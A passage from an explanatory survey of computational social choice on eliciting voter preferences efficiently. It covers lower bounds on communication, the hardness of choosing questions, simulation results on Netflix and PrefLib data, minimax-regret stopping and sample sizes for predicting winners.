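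There are 180 ways to distribute the six rankings among the voters, so the centre needs at least 8 bits in the worst case. The protocol above takes up to 14. For larger elections, de Panafieu and colleagues proved that the lower bound also grows with n (log m)², so the known protocol is the best possible up to a constant factor. But their construction needs at least one voter for every possible ranking, or 6 voters for three candidates and about 3 × 10^64 for fifty. It gives no useful figure for a group of twenty. De Panafieu and colleagues suggest working out exact values for small elections.

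The task is easier if preferences are single-peaked and the centre knows the order of the options. When a meeting time drops out, each supporter's next choice is either the nearest remaining earlier time or the nearest remaining later one, so she can report it with one bit instead of six. The twenty colleagues then send at most 156 bits, and the rate of growth falls to n log m, the same as for plurality.

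### How much the worst case matters

A lower bound means that every protocol needs that many bits in at least one election, though most elections may need fewer. In the Borda construction, the colleagues in each of ten pairs rank the fifty times in opposite orders, so all fifty tie. If the colleagues all had the same favourite, one answer each would be enough.

The bounds for large elections also give only rates of growth, which leave out constant factors. If a protocol always saved a third of the bits, the number it used would still grow in proportion to n m log m. The Borda bound is therefore consistent with savings that voters would notice, and with the average savings found in simulations.

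Kalech and colleagues found a different limit for their round-by-round protocol. Under Borda with more than three voters, even the candidate that finishes last can stay in contention until the final round. With three voters or fewer, it can stay in contention until the second-to-last round. Their example is the four-ballot election described earlier, where the final scores are 9, 8, 8, 8 and 7, and the last-placed candidate is two points behind the winner.

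The scores don't have to be so close for every voter under range voting. Suppose all twenty colleagues give every meeting time a 5, except for one who gives Friday at four a 1 and sends that score last. Until it arrives, the centre can't tell that Friday at four is the only time that doesn't tie for first.

### Choosing whose ballot to collect

A protocol that asks the fewest possible questions is of little use if the centre can't work out what to ask. In their 2002 paper on vote elicitation, Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this can be hard even under the unrealistic assumption that the centre already knows how everyone will vote. Deciding whether k ballots can be enough to settle the result is NP-complete for approval, Borda, Copeland and maximin.

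The proof for approval voting uses the exact-cover puzzle again. The groups are again {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, and the candidates are the six items and w. Each group has one ballot that approves its three items and w, and a fourth ballot approves only w. The centre wants to settle the election with three of the four ballots.

If the centre collects the ballot for w alone and those for {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, then w has three approvals and each item has one, so no item can catch w on the one remaining ballot. But if it collects {3, 4, 5} instead of {4, 5, 6}, item 3 has two approvals and could still tie with w. The same problem arises with any two groups that overlap, or if the centre collects all three group ballots. The centre therefore has to solve the puzzle to find three ballots that are enough.

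In general, there are 3q items and r groups. Conitzer and Sandholm add r − 2q + 2 ballots for w alone. This makes 2r − 2q + 2 ballots in total, of which the centre may collect r − q + 2.

- If q of the groups cover every item exactly once, the centre can collect their ballots and all those for w alone. Then w leads every item by r − q + 1 approvals with only r − q ballots left, so the result is certain.
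- If there is no such cover, any choice of r − q + 2 ballots includes two that approve the same item. The lead over that item is then at most r − q, and the remaining ballots could produce a tie.

Plurality is the exception. The centre first collects the ballots of the winner's supporters. If the result is still open after that, it takes one ballot from each rival's supporters in turn. Suppose Tuesday has eight first places and four other times have three each. After the centre collects Tuesday's eight ballots and seven of the others, no rival has more than two first places. Only five ballots are left, so no rival can get more than seven first places, and the centre can stop after 15 ballots. Collecting all of one rival's ballots before moving on to the next would have taken 16.

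A real centre can at best guess how people will vote, perhaps from earlier elections. Its problem is in general at least as hard as when the votes are known, because a perfect guess is a special case. For a small group, though, a computer can check every subset of the ballots. Twenty ballots have about a million subsets, and under approval or Borda it is easy to check whether each one settles the result. A centre can also save its voters some work without finding the smallest set.

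### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

With piecemeal questioning, the centre must choose which comparisons to ask about as well as which voters to ask. Ding and Lin's *Voting with Partial Information* studies what they call a deciding set for a candidate. This is a set of comparisons whose answers, whatever they are, settle whether that candidate wins.

In their example, three voters choose among a, b and c by plurality, and a tie for first place counts as winning. Voter 1 has ranked a first, b second and c third. Voter 2 has said only that she prefers b to c, and voter 3 only that she prefers c to a. Two questions are enough to decide whether a wins, one asking voter 2 to compare a with b and the other asking voter 3 to compare b with c. If both voters answer b, then b has two first places and a loses. Otherwise, a wins, either outright or in a tie.

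Ding and Lin proved that each candidate has exactly one minimal deciding set, a deciding set from which the centre can't remove any comparison. A comparison belongs to this set if, for some answers to all the other comparisons, its answer determines whether the candidate wins.

If the centre can contact voters only once, it needs to send the whole minimal deciding set together. This set can be large early in a vote. Before the twenty colleagues have answered anything, any colleague's comparison of two times could decide a close plurality election, because those two times might be at the top of that colleague's ranking. The minimal deciding set for each time therefore contains all 24,500 comparisons. If the centre can choose each comparison after seeing the previous answers, it can find every colleague's favourite with 49 comparisons each, or 980 in total.

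A centre that asks one question at a time may also get lucky with a comparison outside the set. In the example, it could ask voter 3 to compare a with b. If she prefers a, her full ranking must be c, a, b. Her vote goes to c, so this single answer guarantees a at least a tie. If she prefers b, the centre still doesn't know whether her favourite is b or c.

Ding and Lin found a fast way to compute the minimal deciding set for plurality and veto. For Borda and the other scoring rules, deciding whether a comparison belongs to the set is NP-complete, because finding possible winners is hard. A candidate that isn't already certain to win has an empty minimal deciding set exactly when it can't win, so if the centre could compute these sets quickly, it could also quickly find every possible winner.

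A simpler approach is to ask only about candidates that can still win. *Incompleteness and Incomparability in Preference Aggregation*, by Pini, Rossi and colleagues, shows that this is enough, and that the centre can finish in polynomial time, if the rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this condition, the group's ordering of two candidates depends only on how the voters compare those two.

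Few familiar rules meet the condition. Pini and colleagues' examples include the Pareto rule, which places x above y only if at least one voter prefers x and nobody prefers y, and so leaves many pairs of candidates unranked. Range voting also satisfies the condition, as Kalech and colleagues note, but Borda does not. Suppose Monday leads Tuesday by one Borda point, and the last voter prefers Tuesday. If she ranks Friday between them, Tuesday gains two points on Monday and overtakes it. If she ranks Friday above or below both, Tuesday gains only one point and they tie. So the centre has to ask her about Friday even if Friday cannot win.

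Under STV, the centre may be unable to find a reasonably short list of candidates to ask about. Pini and colleagues proved that, for any fixed number k, it is NP-hard to produce a list that includes every possible winner and is always less than k times as long as a list of only the possible winners.

### Asking each person about only a few candidates

So far, the centre has been able to return to the same voter as often as necessary. Some online platforms can't do this. On Polis, for instance, participants submit opinions and vote on those of others, but there are too many for each person to consider, so the platform shows everyone a selection. (Taiwan's government used Polis to gauge opinion on regulating ride-sharing apps.)

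*Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) models a centre that can ask about at most t of the m candidates at a time. The centre chooses a set of up to t candidates and learns exactly what share of the population would rank them in each order. It can do this for as many sets as it likes, but it doesn't question named voters and can't connect one person's answers about different sets.

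Three small electorates show why this can be a problem. In each, a quarter of the population holds each of the four listed rankings.

| Electorate | Rankings | First places for a, b, c | Plurality winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b c, c b a, a c b, b c a | 50%, 25%, 25% | a |
| 2 | b a c, c a b, b c a, a c b | 25%, 50%, 25% | b |
| 3 | c a b, b a c, c b a, a b c | 25%, 25%, 50% | c |

If the centre can ask about only two candidates at a time, it finds in all three electorates that half the population prefers one and half prefers the other, whichever pair it asks about. It therefore can't tell the electorates apart and can only guess the plurality winner, with a one-in-three chance of being right.

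Halpern and colleagues proved that, with any number of candidates, the centre may be unable to identify the plurality winner even if it can ask about all but one of the candidates at a time. With fifty candidates, for example, it could know exactly how the population would rank every set of 49 and still not know who won. In the worst case, no method does better than picking a candidate at random. They proved the same result for STV.

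These results are consistent with the protocols in which a centre finds a voter's favourite by comparing two candidates at a time, because there the centre puts all the comparisons to the same voter and can combine her answers. If each voter will consider only a few candidates, recruiting more voters doesn't make up for the missing information.

Other rules still work with small sets. Borda needs only pairs, because a candidate's Borda points on a ballot equal the number of rivals it beats there. For each t, Halpern and colleagues identified exactly which scoring rules the centre can compute. Counting how often a candidate comes first in sets of three helps show why plurality is not among them. With four candidates, each appears in three of the four possible sets. A voter's favourite comes first in all three of its sets, and her second choice comes first only in the set without the favourite.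 The count therefore gives 3 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for the rest, whereas plurality gives no points for second place.

Even when the centre can compute a rule, it may need to ask about many sets of candidates. To be certain of finding the Borda winner among fifty candidates by asking about pairs, it has to ask about all 1,225 pairs in the worst case. If it can ask about five candidates at a time, it needs at least 123 sets, because each set contains ten pairs. With three candidates, a centre that may ask about only two of the three pairs can't guarantee more than a 50% chance of naming a Borda winner, even if it chooses the pairs at random.

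Finding a Condorcet winner requires comparing far fewer pairs. Halpern and colleagues describe a method from earlier work in which the centre runs a knockout tournament and then compares the champion with every candidate it hasn't yet met. With fifty candidates, this takes at most 93 comparisons. A Condorcet winner always wins a knockout, so if the champion loses or draws any comparison, no Condorcet winner exists.

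## Simulations of exact stopping

Researchers have used simulations to measure how many questions a centre can skip in ordinary elections. A program answers the centre's questions from complete ballots, and the researchers count the answers the centre needs before it has a necessary winner.

### Meetings and films

Kalech and colleagues tested their round-by-round protocol on a simulated calendar of five days with ten slots a day. Groups of 4, 10 or 30 voters had to choose one of the 50 slots, and the researchers varied how much the voters agreed:

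- With uniform preferences, every voter scored every slot at random.
- With one peak, everyone tended to prefer the middle of the day.
- With three peaks, the group split into three camps that preferred different times of day.

They ran each experiment 50 times. They also drew six sets of 50 voters and 50 films from the Netflix Prize data, which contains over 100 million film ratings from 1 to 5.

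The average saving was 35%. It ranged from 18% to 52% depending on how preferences were distributed, and from 25% to 45% depending on group size. With 50 slots, each voter still names about 33 of them at a saving of 35%, 41 at 18%, and 24 at 52%.

### Why agreement shortens the vote

Groups with one peak finished soonest, followed by groups with random preferences and then groups with three peaks. Groups with three peaks probably took longest because they are divided into three camps, and a slot popular with one camp comes late in the other two camps' rankings, so the centre has to wait longer to learn its score.

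Larger groups also needed more rounds. Kalech and colleagues explain this by the falling chance that all the voters name the same slot early on. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* proves a bound for Borda that helps to explain both effects. With n voters and m candidates, a perfect score is n(m−1) points, which a candidate gets if everyone ranks it first. If the centre asks for next favourites, the number of answers q that it needs to prove that w wins satisfies

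q ≥ n(m−1) − score(w).

The centre needs at least one answer for every point by which the winner falls short of a perfect score of n(m−1). Each answer lowers by one point the most that the voter could still give an unnamed candidate. After q answers, every rival's highest possible score is therefore at least n(m−1) − q, and the centre can't stop while that is more than the winner's score.

When twenty colleagues rank fifty time slots, a perfect score is 980. The centre needs at least 180 answers if the winner gets 800 points, and at least 380 if it gets 600. With random rankings of fifty slots, the winner gets about 81% of a perfect score in a group of 4 and about 62% in a group of 30. Even a centre that knew the ballots in advance would need at least 19% of the answers in the small group and 38% in the large one.

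### Ties between films

Kalech and colleagues also found that the centre eliminates candidates sooner when each voter's scores are more spread out. To test this, they turned the Netflix ratings into Borda ballots by breaking ties at random. For example, if a voter had given three films the lowest rating, those films got 0, 1 and 2 points in a random order. The centre needed fewer rounds under Borda than under range voting with the original ratings.

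This follows from the protocol. A voter who gives ten films five stars sends a 5 in each of the first ten rounds, and during those rounds any film she hasn't named could also get a 5 from her. Under Borda, the most she could give an unnamed film falls by one point every round.

In the scheduling simulation with one peak, the researchers did the reverse and replaced scores with ranks but kept the ties, so that scores of 8, 5, 5 and 1 became 2, 1, 1 and 0. Range voting now finished sooner because its scores kept the larger gaps between slots.

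The Netflix result for Borda depends partly on the random tie-breaking. A voter who rates fifty films on a five-point scale leaves at least 225 of the 1,225 pairs tied, even if she uses all five ratings equally often. The program orders these pairs automatically, but a real voter would have to think harder about them or make up an order. Borda's result therefore benefits from distinctions that the voters never made.

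### Compared with the fewest answers possible

A saving of 35% could mean that the protocol includes unnecessary questions or that the elections were close. To distinguish between these explanations, *The Art of Calling the Winner* compares the protocol with a centre that knows every ballot in advance and only has to prove who won. For each election, an optimisation program finds the smallest set of next-favourite answers sufficient for that proof.

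The study used elections with complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and set a 60-second limit for finding the smallest set. The limit excluded less than 1% of the elections and left at least 7,000 for each of seven rules: Borda, plurality, veto, Copeland, maximin, approval of the top half of the candidates, and a harmonic rule that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

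The version of the protocol that stops asking voters once they have named all the surviving candidates typically needed about twice the minimum number of answers. The median ratio of answers used to the minimum was slightly lower for Borda and slightly higher for veto, and it showed no clear upward trend as the number of candidates grew. These results are much better than the worst case. The same paper proves that for Copeland and maximin, the worst ratio under any protocol grows in proportion to the number of candidates. For Borda, this protocol's worst ratio grows at least as fast as the square root of that number.

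Some of the gap is unavoidable because a real centre doesn't know whom to ask first. Suppose the vote uses plurality and eleven of the twenty colleagues like Tuesday best. Ten of their answers would prove that no other day can beat it, but a centre that doesn't know who they are may have to ask nearly everyone. The paper proves that no protocol using next-favourite questions can guarantee a ratio below 2 for plurality or below 3 for Borda.

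Leaving out voters who had nothing more to add made a noticeable difference under Borda and a modest one under Copeland, maximin and the harmonic rule. It made no difference under plurality, veto or top-half approval, where the centre usually can't drop candidates early.

Ideally, the centre would question each voter only until she names the eventual winner. In the experiments, however, the number of questions the protocol asked a voter had almost no correlation with where she ranked the winner. A colleague who ranks the winning time third usually answers as many questions as one who ranks it thirtieth. The paper also describes a Borda protocol that has a better worst-case guarantee and concentrates its questions on a few strong candidates, but the experiments don't include it.

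### One voter and one question at a time

A centre can also choose each question separately, an approach Dery developed in a doctoral thesis. Two journal articles cover the same line of work. *Reaching a Joint Decision with Minimal Elicitation of Voter Preferences* (Dery, Kalech and colleagues, 2014) deals with ratings, and *Preference elicitation for group decision using the Borda voting rule* (Naamani-Dery, Golan and colleagues, 2015) deals with comparisons.

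Under range voting, the centre asks one voter to rate one item at a time. It starts with an estimate of how likely each rating is, based on how people with similar tastes have rated the item, and can update its estimates after every answer. The estimates affect only which question the centre asks next, and it still stops only when it has found a necessary winner.

The thesis compares two ways to choose the question. The information-gain method looks for the answer that would most reduce the uncertainty about who will win. If item j has probability p(j) of winning, the uncertainty is the entropy

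H = −Σ p(j) log₂ p(j),

which is zero when one item is certain to win. For each possible question, the centre works out the entropy after each possible answer and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then asks the question with the lowest average.

The expected-score method is simpler. The centre picks the item with the highest possible total, then asks the voter likely to rate it highest. Items the centre knows little about have high possible totals, so it tries many items at first. As low ratings come in, it shifts its questions away from the weak ones.

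In an example from the thesis, three voters rate two films from 1 to 3. The table shows what the centre knows before its first question.

| Possible question | Chance of a 1, 2 or 3 | Expected rating | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1, film 1 | 20%, 20%, 60% | 2.4 | 0.073 |
| Voter 2, film 1 | 40%, 30%, 30% | 1.9 | 0.065 |
| Voter 3, film 1 | 30%, 30%, 40% | 2.1 | 0.071 |
| Voter 1, film 2 | 20%, 20%, 60% | 2.4 | 0.051 |
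| Voter 2, film 2 | 50%, 20%, 30% | 1.8 | 0.084 |
| Voter 3, film 2 | 70%, 10%, 20% | 1.5 | 0.076 |

(The thesis prints 2.3 as voter 3's expected rating for film 1. The correct figure is 2.1, and the choice of question is the same.)

Under the information-gain method, the centre asks voter 2 about film 2. Both films could still reach 9 points, so under the expected-score method the centre starts with film 1 and asks voter 1 about it. If she gives it a 2, film 1 can reach at most 8, and the centre asks about film 2 next.

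### Results with ratings

For the main test, Dery found 111 Netflix users who had all rated the same 116 films and divided their ratings into 32 smaller elections, ranging from 10 voters and 10 films to 30 of each. The table shows the average share of ratings that the centre had to ask for.

| Method | With updated estimates | Without updating |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 51% | 60–61% |
| Information gain | 63–77% | 82–90% |
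| Next favourite | 91% | 91% |
| Random questions | 95% | 95% |

The results are ranges because the initial estimates were built from either 100 or 1,000 users' ratings. When the information-gain method updated its estimates, it did better with the smaller set because each new answer changed them more. With updating, it needed only 48% of the ratings in the 30-by-30 elections.

The expected-score method also did best on ratings of 16 restaurants and 23 pubs and clubs by 90 students at Ben-Gurion University. Expected score and information gain did about equally well on sushi rankings, where the centre began with no information about anyone's tastes. Information gain did better in simulated elections where the voters' ratings followed no clear pattern, because there was no obvious favourite to ask about. But it takes much longer to compute, because the centre has to consider every possible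 answer to every possible question.

Next-favourite questions saved only 9%, while Kalech and colleagues had reported average savings of 25% to 45% across group sizes. Dery attributes this to their protocol, which was not designed for single questions and does not use probabilities. Another reason may be that the thesis always assumes an unrated film could still get the top rating. If the centre assumed this for next-favourite answers too, it ignored the fact that a voter can't rate an unnamed film above the last one she named. Rivals would then stay in contention until the voters sent their low ratings, which come last.

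### Results with comparisons

For Borda, the centre asks one voter to choose between two items. It keeps a probability for every ranking each voter might hold, and estimates each item's chance of winning by drawing 300 random complete profiles from these probabilities. Even five films have 120 possible rankings, so the experiments used only five films or six kinds of sushi.

One method is to ask the question that is expected to most increase the leading item's chance of winning. This reduced the number of comparisons by up to 60% and did about 15% better than asking random questions. The information-gain method did no better than random.

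The thesis gives an example of how information gain can mislead. Suppose one of six items has a 90% chance of winning and the others have 2% each. An answer that changes the chances to 88%, 11% and 0.25% for each of the other four lowers the entropy from 0.70 to 0.60 bits, even though the leader is now less likely to win. (The thesis prints 0.025 instead of 0.0025 for the last four, but its entropy figure matches 0.0025.)

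Both methods face a more basic difficulty because exact stopping requires the centre to rule out every completion in which the leader loses, however unlikely. An item can have a 99% chance of winning long before it is a necessary winner, and questions that raise its chances may rule out few of the remaining completions in which it loses.

The Borda figures probably understate the possible saving. The thesis compares one item's lowest score with another's highest, which is the test that Xia and Conitzer corrected because it can miss a necessary winner. Suppose ten voters all have film w as their favourite among five, and the centre only asks them to compare w with its rivals a, b, c and d. By the formula in the thesis, the centre needs at least 33 comparisons. With the corrected test, 26 can be enough:

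- Three voters compare w with c and d.
- One voter compares w with a and b.
- Three voters compare w with a, b and c.
- Three voters compare w with a, b and d.

Film w then leads every rival by at least one point in every completion. For example, three voters haven't compared w with film a, and each could put film a two points ahead. The other seven each put w at least one point ahead, so its lead over film a is at least 7 − 6 = 1.

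### Which savings are comparable

| Study | What the centre asks for | What the study counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalech and colleagues | Every voter's next favourite | Rounds, as a share of the maximum | 35% saved on average |
| *The Art of Calling the Winner* | A voter's next favourite | Answers, as a multiple of the fewest possible | Typically close to 2 |
| Dery, range voting | One voter's rating of one item | Ratings, as a share of all ratings | 49% saved with expected score on Netflix |
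| Dery, Borda | One voter's choice between two items | Comparisons, as a share of the total | Up to 60% saved |

The two range-voting figures, 35% and 49%, use the same scale, because every voter sends one value per round and so the share of rounds equals the share of values. But they are not good evidence of which method is better, because the elections differ in size and Dery's centre also had past ratings to guide it. The two results for next-favourite questions also differ widely, which is another reason for caution. The comparison of four methods on the same Netflix elections is more reliable.

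The 60% saving for comparisons can't be measured directly against the saving for ratings, because a comparison takes one bit and a rating from 1 to 5 takes up to three. The 60% also assumes a baseline of ten comparisons, one for each pair of the five films, of which the centre asks four. A centre that uses transitivity can always find a voter's full ranking with seven comparisons, and against that baseline asking four saves only 43%.

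The percentage saved at a ratio of 2 depends on the minimum. With 980 answers in total, collecting twice the minimum saves about 80% if the minimum is 100 and nothing if it is 490.

None of these studies measures STV, but asking each of the twenty colleagues for a new favourite only when the old one drops out guarantees that they give 94% fewer names.

The choice of data also affects the results. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024) recommends using several data sources and notes that researchers often haven't. Kalech and colleagues used one simulation and one set of real ratings. The PrefLib study covers many more elections, but only those in which people had ranked every candidate, so it leaves out voters who would find a full ranking too much work.

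### Effort, interruptions and honesty

The simulations read each answer from a finished ballot, so they don't measure the effort a person would spend working out her order. If a voter ranks fifty slots by comparing pairs, finding her top 33 in order takes at least 166 comparisons in the worst case, while the whole ranking takes at least 215. The average saving of 35% in answers is therefore about 23% in comparisons.

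Simulations also leave out the time spent waiting. In an election with 30 voters and 30 films, the expected-score method would ask about 459 questions if it needed 51% of the ratings. Each question depends on the previous answer, so if people take an hour to reply, the vote lasts about 19 days. A round-by-round vote takes at most 30 hours at the same pace because everyone answers at once, but it may interrupt each voter up to 30 times instead of about 15. Dery assumes that every question is equally burdensome, which ignores any difference between one long session and fifteen short interruptions.

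The simulated voters also always reply, and they reply honestly. Kalech and colleagues describe range voting as "very susceptible to manipulation" but assume that nobody tries it. A real voter who knows the protocol could learn from the questions she is asked. Under the expected-score method, for instance, she can infer from a question about a film that it can still win, and she may take that into account when she rates it.

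## Stopping before the winner is certain

The centre can ask many fewer questions than exact stopping requires if the group accepts some risk that the winner will differ from the one the complete profile would give.

### A fixed number of rounds

Kalech and colleagues proposed a greedy version of their round-by-round protocol, with two numbers, P and Q, fixed in advance:

1. Voters name their next favourites for P rounds. If a necessary winner appears, the centre stops as usual.
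2. Otherwise, the centre shortlists the Q candidates with the highest minimum scores, using their maximum scores to separate ties.
3. Every voter fills in any missing scores for the shortlist, and the centre declares the highest total the winner.

The shortlist may leave out the real winner. In their example, three voters score three candidates from 1 to 10.

| | c1 | c2 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
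| Voter 2 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Voter 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 27 |

In round one the voters send 10 for c1, 10 for c2 and 9 for c3, so the minimum scores are 12, 12 and 11. With P = 1 and Q = 2, the centre shortlists c1 and c2 and elects c1 with 14 points, although c3 has 27. This takes seven of the nine scores. The exact protocol needs only six to find c3, because after two rounds c3's total is final and neither rival can get more than 22.

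Under range voting, the centre can never elect any of the Q−1 lowest-scoring candidates, because its choice beats the other Q−1 on the shortlist. Under Borda, it can elect even the lowest-scoring candidate. Suppose two voters rank five candidates c1, c3, c4, c5, c2, two rank them c2, c4, c3, c5, c1, and one ranks them c5, c1, c2, c3, c4. Then c5 comes last with 8 points, while c1 and c3 tie for first with 11. With P = 1 and Q = 3, the shortlist is c1, c2 and c5. If the centre runs a Borda count among only these three, c5 wins with 6 points, against 5 for c1 and 4 for c2. Removing c3 and c4 cuts c1's lead over c5 on each of the first two ballots from three points to one. The centre could instead ask for each shortlisted candidate's place in the full ranking, but voters would then have to think about the other candidates too.

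Kalech and colleagues tested the greedy version on the same calendars and film ratings as the exact one. They counted messages in both directions, so n voters exchange at most Pn + 2Qn. On the film data, P = 3 and Q = 1 gave the best quality for the number of messages. That is at most 5n messages, compared with 50n for every rating of fifty films, which is a saving of 90%. The exact protocol saved 35% on average. (With Q = 1 there is nobody to compare the leader with, so the centre could skip the last step and save slightly more.)

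They measured the chosen candidate's quality as a percentage of the real winner's, with 100% meaning that the centre had found the real winner. Quality was high after a few rounds. It was highest when everyone preferred the same part of the day and lowest when the group split into three camps. But high percentages are easy to reach if the measure compares total scores. A film that averages 3.6 stars gets 90% against a winner that averages 4.0, and a film that everybody gives one star still gets 25%. The centre also can't compute this percentage during a real vote, because it would need the complete profile.

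### Minimax regret

Lu and Boutilier, in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, proposed a measure of risk that the centre can compute while the vote is still going on. In any completion, a candidate's shortfall is the winner's score minus its own. The candidate's maximum regret is its largest shortfall in any completion:

MR(a) = max over completions T of (highest score in T − score of a in T).

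If the centre has to stop now, it picks the candidate with the smallest maximum regret. This value, called the minimax regret, limits how far the chosen candidate can be behind the real winner, whatever the missing answers are.

Under scoring rules, the ballot-by-ballot calculation that tests for a necessary winner also gives the regret, because a's largest shortfall against w is its smallest lead over w with the sign reversed. With top-t ballots, the regret is the highest maximum score among a's rivals minus a's minimum score, or zero if that is negative. The table shows this calculation for the earlier Borda election with three voters and four candidates.

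| Candidate | Bounds after round 1 | Maximum regret | Bounds after round 2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 3 to 7 | 4 | 3 to 5 | 4 |
| c2 | 3 to 7 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| c3 | 3 to 7 | 4 | 3 to 5 | 4 |
| c4 | 0 to 6 | 7 | 2 to 4 | 5 |

A candidate's maximum regret is zero exactly when it is a necessary co-winner, because both conditions mean that no other candidate has a higher score in any completion. Exact stopping is therefore the special case in which the group tolerates no regret, though the chosen candidate may still tie with others.

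Accepting a winner that may be a few points short of the best can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. The earlier election that was decided by one point took 399 answers to settle. After only 42 answers, a and b each had 370 points, and the one colleague who hadn't named them could give either at most 17 more. If the centre had stopped then and picked either one, its choice would have been at most 17 points behind, less than 5% of the winner's score.

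The candidate with the smallest maximum regret may have no chance of winning. *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (Bentert and Skowron, 2020) gives an example with five candidates and a rule that awards 3 points for first place, 0 for last and 1 for every place in between. There are four voters. B, C, D and E are each ranked first by one of them, and all four rank A second. A is certain to get 4 points. The other four candidates share the remaining 20, so at least one of them gets 5 or more and A can't win. But each of them could get as few as 3 points while another gets 6, so their maximum regret is 3, while A's is 2.

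Lu and Boutilier see no problem in choosing such a compromise candidate. A group that objects can instead pick the possible winner with the least regret, though finding the possible winners is hard for many voting rules. Computing regret is at least as hard as testing for a necessary co-winner, so there is no fast general method of computing it for Copeland or ranked pairs unless coNP-complete problems can also be solved fast. Lu and Boutilier found fast methods for scoring rules, maximin and Bucklin.

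### Using regret to choose the next question

The centre can also use regret to decide what to ask. Lu and Boutilier's method takes the candidate a with the smallest maximum regret and the rival w that could be furthest ahead of it. Unless an answer reduces w's possible lead over a, a's regret stays the same. The centre therefore looks for a useful question on each ballot:

- If the voter hasn't compared a with w, it asks her to.
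- If she prefers w to a, the worst case has as many candidates as possible between them, so the centre asks a question that could show some of them to be elsewhere.
- If she prefers a to w, the worst case has as few candidates as possible between them, so the centre asks a question that could put more there.

It then picks the question that could reduce w's lead the most if the answer favours a. Under scoring rules, the centre never asks for a comparison it could have inferred, and it always eventually reaches zero regret.

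The same idea works with next-favourite questions, where the centre only has to choose a voter. Suppose each colleague has named their three favourite times out of fifty. Asking someone who has named neither a nor w could reduce w's lead by 47 points, and asking someone who has named only w could reduce it by 46. Asking someone who has named only a could reduce it by just 1, and asking someone who has named both can't change it.

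Lu and Boutilier tested the method under Borda on two sets of real rankings. One contains 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The other contains 3,662 ballots from the 2002 Irish election in Dublin North. Each of these ballots ranks all twelve candidates, which fewer than one in ten voters did. The table shows the average number of answers per voter before the regret reached zero.

| Data and type of answer | Regret-based questions | Questions that reveal the most pairs | Random questions | Full ranking |
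|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, comparisons | 11.8 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 25 |
| Sushi, next favourites | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Dublin North, comparisons | 18.6 | 31.8 | 31.2 | 33 |
| Dublin North, next favourites | 5.5 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 11 |

When voters are asked for their next favourite, choosing the question that adds the most new pairs means questioning everyone in turn, as in the round-by-round protocol. Choosing the voter by regret needed about a fifth fewer answers than this. Choosing by regret made a larger difference with comparisons, where the other two methods saved almost no answers in Dublin North.

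The savings above come from stopping only when the winner is certain, apart from ties. Stopping earlier saves much more. In Dublin North, the regret-based method cut the regret to 18% of its starting value after 5.8 comparisons per voter, while the other two methods needed 24 to 26. The regret-based method then needed another 12.8 comparisons per voter to bring the regret to zero. But 18% is not a strong guarantee. With twelve candidates, the regret starts at 11 points per voter, so 18% is about 2 points, and the chosen candidate could still be two places below the real winner on the average ballot.

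In generated elections with 100 voters and 20 options, the centre had to ask more questions when voters agreed less. When the rankings were completely random, it had to collect almost all of each one.

Finding the next question took a few milliseconds. The sushi vote involved about 59,000 comparisons, asked one at a time, so waiting for replies would again be the main delay. Lu and Boutilier suggest adapting the method to ask questions in batches.

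### A candidate's chance of winning

Regret gives an implausible completion as much weight as a likely one. If the centre has some idea of how people vote, it could instead stop when one candidate's chance of winning passes a threshold, such as 95%.

The simplest estimate of a candidate's chance of winning is the share of completions in which the candidate wins. In the first plurality example, with ties broken in the order b, a, c, candidate b won in four of the six completions and c in two. If all six are equally likely, b has a two-thirds chance. But the result depended only on whether voter 2's favourite was b or c. If 60% of people who prefer b to a like c best, c has a 60% chance.

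Even when every completion is equally likely, the exact share of completions in which a candidate wins can be hard to compute. Lu and Boutilier cite a proof by Bachrach and colleagues that counting these completions is #P-hard, so a fast way to count them would also solve every problem in NP quickly. Bachrach and colleagues also gave a fast way to estimate the share by random sampling.

With top-t ballots, the centre can produce a random completion by shuffling the unnamed candidates on each ballot. If it does this 10,000 times, the share of completions in which a wins will be within about one percentage point of the true share 95% of the time. But sampling can't establish that a is certain to win, because a may lose in some rare completion even if it wins in all 10,000 samples.

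Hazon and colleagues allow each voter to have any probability distribution over rankings. Their method adds one voter at a time and tracks the probability of every possible set of scores. Under plurality with twenty voters, there are only 231 possible sets of scores for three candidates, but about 10^17 for fifty.

The answer also depends heavily on the probabilities the centre starts with. In *Can We Predict the Election Outcome from Sampled Votes?*, Micha and Shah consider two candidates, *a* and *b*, with a quarter of the ballots counted, all for *b*. If each voter independently had more than an 80% chance of preferring *a*, the centre should still predict that *a* will win, because *a* would get about 60% of the whole vote from the remaining ballots. If the chance was below 60%, it should predict *b*. In practice, so many ballots for *b* would be a good reason to doubt the 80% figure.

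### Asking only some of the voters

Pollsters predict elections by applying the voting rule to the ballots of a random sample of voters, without assuming probabilities for each voter's ranking. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, worked out how many ballots the sample needs to give the right winner with probability at least 1 − δ. They assume that the margin of victory, the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to produce a different winner, is at least εn, where n is the total number of ballots.

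Suppose a beats b by 55% to 45%, so ε is 0.05. The sample misleads the centre only if a's share in it is at least five percentage points too low. By the bound that Bhattacharyya and Dey use, the probability of an error that large in a sample of s ballots is less than

2 × e^(−2sε²).

To make this at most 1%, the centre needs 1,060 ballots, whether the electorate has ten thousand voters or ten million. But the number grows quickly as the margin narrows, reaching about 106,000 at 50.5% to 49.5%.

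For more candidates, the table shows how fast a sufficient sample grows, apart from constant factors.

| Rule | Sample grows with |
|---|---|
| Plurality, plurality with runoff | log(1/δ) / ε² |
| k-approval | log(k/δ) / ε² |
| Borda, approval, maximin, Bucklin | log(m/δ) / ε² |
| Copeland | log³(m/δ) / ε² |
| STV | m² (m + log(1/δ)) / ε² |

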